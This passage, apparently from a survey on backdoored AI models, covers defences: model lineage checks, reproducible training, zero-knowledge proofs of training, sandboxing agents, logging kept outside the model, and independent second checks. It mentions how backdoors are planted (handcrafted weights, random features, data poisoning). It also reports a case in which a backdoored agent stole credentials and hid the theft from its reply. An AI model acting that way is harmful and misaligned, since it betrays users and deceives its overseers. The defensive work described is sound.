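Lineage tools record which model each copy came from. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally declares the parent model and can lie about it. A defender can partly check the claim by comparing weights, because fine-tuned copies of one original resemble each other far more than models trained separately. The comparison can support the claimed ancestry, but it doesn't show that the changes were harmless. Lineage records are perhaps most useful after someone finds a backdoor, because they can show which other models may have inherited it.

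### Repeating or proving the training

A buyer who doubts a supplier's account of how it made a model could repeat the process and compare the results. This is realistic for a conversion such as quantization, because the same program applied to the same original should give the same file. Anyone with the original can therefore check a quantized copy at little cost. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, although developers can remove most of the variation between runs if they accept slower training. Repeating the pre-training of a large model is too expensive for nearly everyone.

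A cryptographic proof of training would spare the buyer the work. The supplier commits to the data and the training program, then proves that running the program on the data produced exactly these weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer can check this without seeing the data. Hong and colleagues suggested such proofs as an answer to handcrafted backdoors. Researchers have since begun to apply them to language models. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites VeriLoRA, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify fine-tuning. Generating the proofs takes much more computation than the training, and the approach still appears to be a research topic rather than something a buyer can ask for.

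A proof that the weights came from ordinary training on labelled examples would take away much of what weight access gives an attacker. It would show that nobody wrote a rule into the weights by hand, and Kaneko's theorem would then rule out trigger rules that are too hard to learn. The proof would also have to cover the starting weights and the random numbers, because controlling those is enough to plant the random-features backdoor by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. An attacker could still install a simple trigger by poisoning the data.

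### Limiting what the model can do

The owner can also assume the model has a backdoor and limit the damage it can do. This works best for agents, because their most dangerous payloads are actions. If the agent's computer can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, a backdoored model can still produce a command to download the attacker's program, but the download fails. The agent in *SilentCall* sent the user's credentials to the attacker, which it could not have done if the credentials had been stored where it couldn't read them. A shopping agent doesn't need to see a card number if a separate payment service holds it and pays only the shop the user has approved.

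Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the prompt is no protection, because a backdoored model may ignore it when the trigger is present. This software should run in the operating system or on a separate machine, where no code supplied with the model can alter it.

Records of an agent's actions should also come from outside the model. The agent in *SilentCall* left the theft out of its reply, but a log kept by the program that runs its commands would have included the extra command. Asking the user to approve each command could also expose it, though people who approve hundreds of routine commands a day are likely to stop reading them.

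These limits can make an agent less useful, because it needs some access to do its work. An agent that can send email or publish code can hide stolen data in a message it is allowed to send, and filters can miss data that the model has disguised. Separate permissions for each task reduce this risk. For example, an agent that summarises a company's documents needs no internet connection, and one that searches the web needs no access to the documents. Some limits can be proved to hold. Küchler and colleagues, for instance, check that one user's data can't reach another user's answer.

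Restricting a model's actions doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with a slanted summary or a false match between two faces. In these cases, the owner can only limit how much depends on a single answer. A border agency can require a second, independently trained model to agree before a gate opens. A bank can have an employee review every loan above a certain amount, though an applicant with a secret trigger could still get smaller loans.
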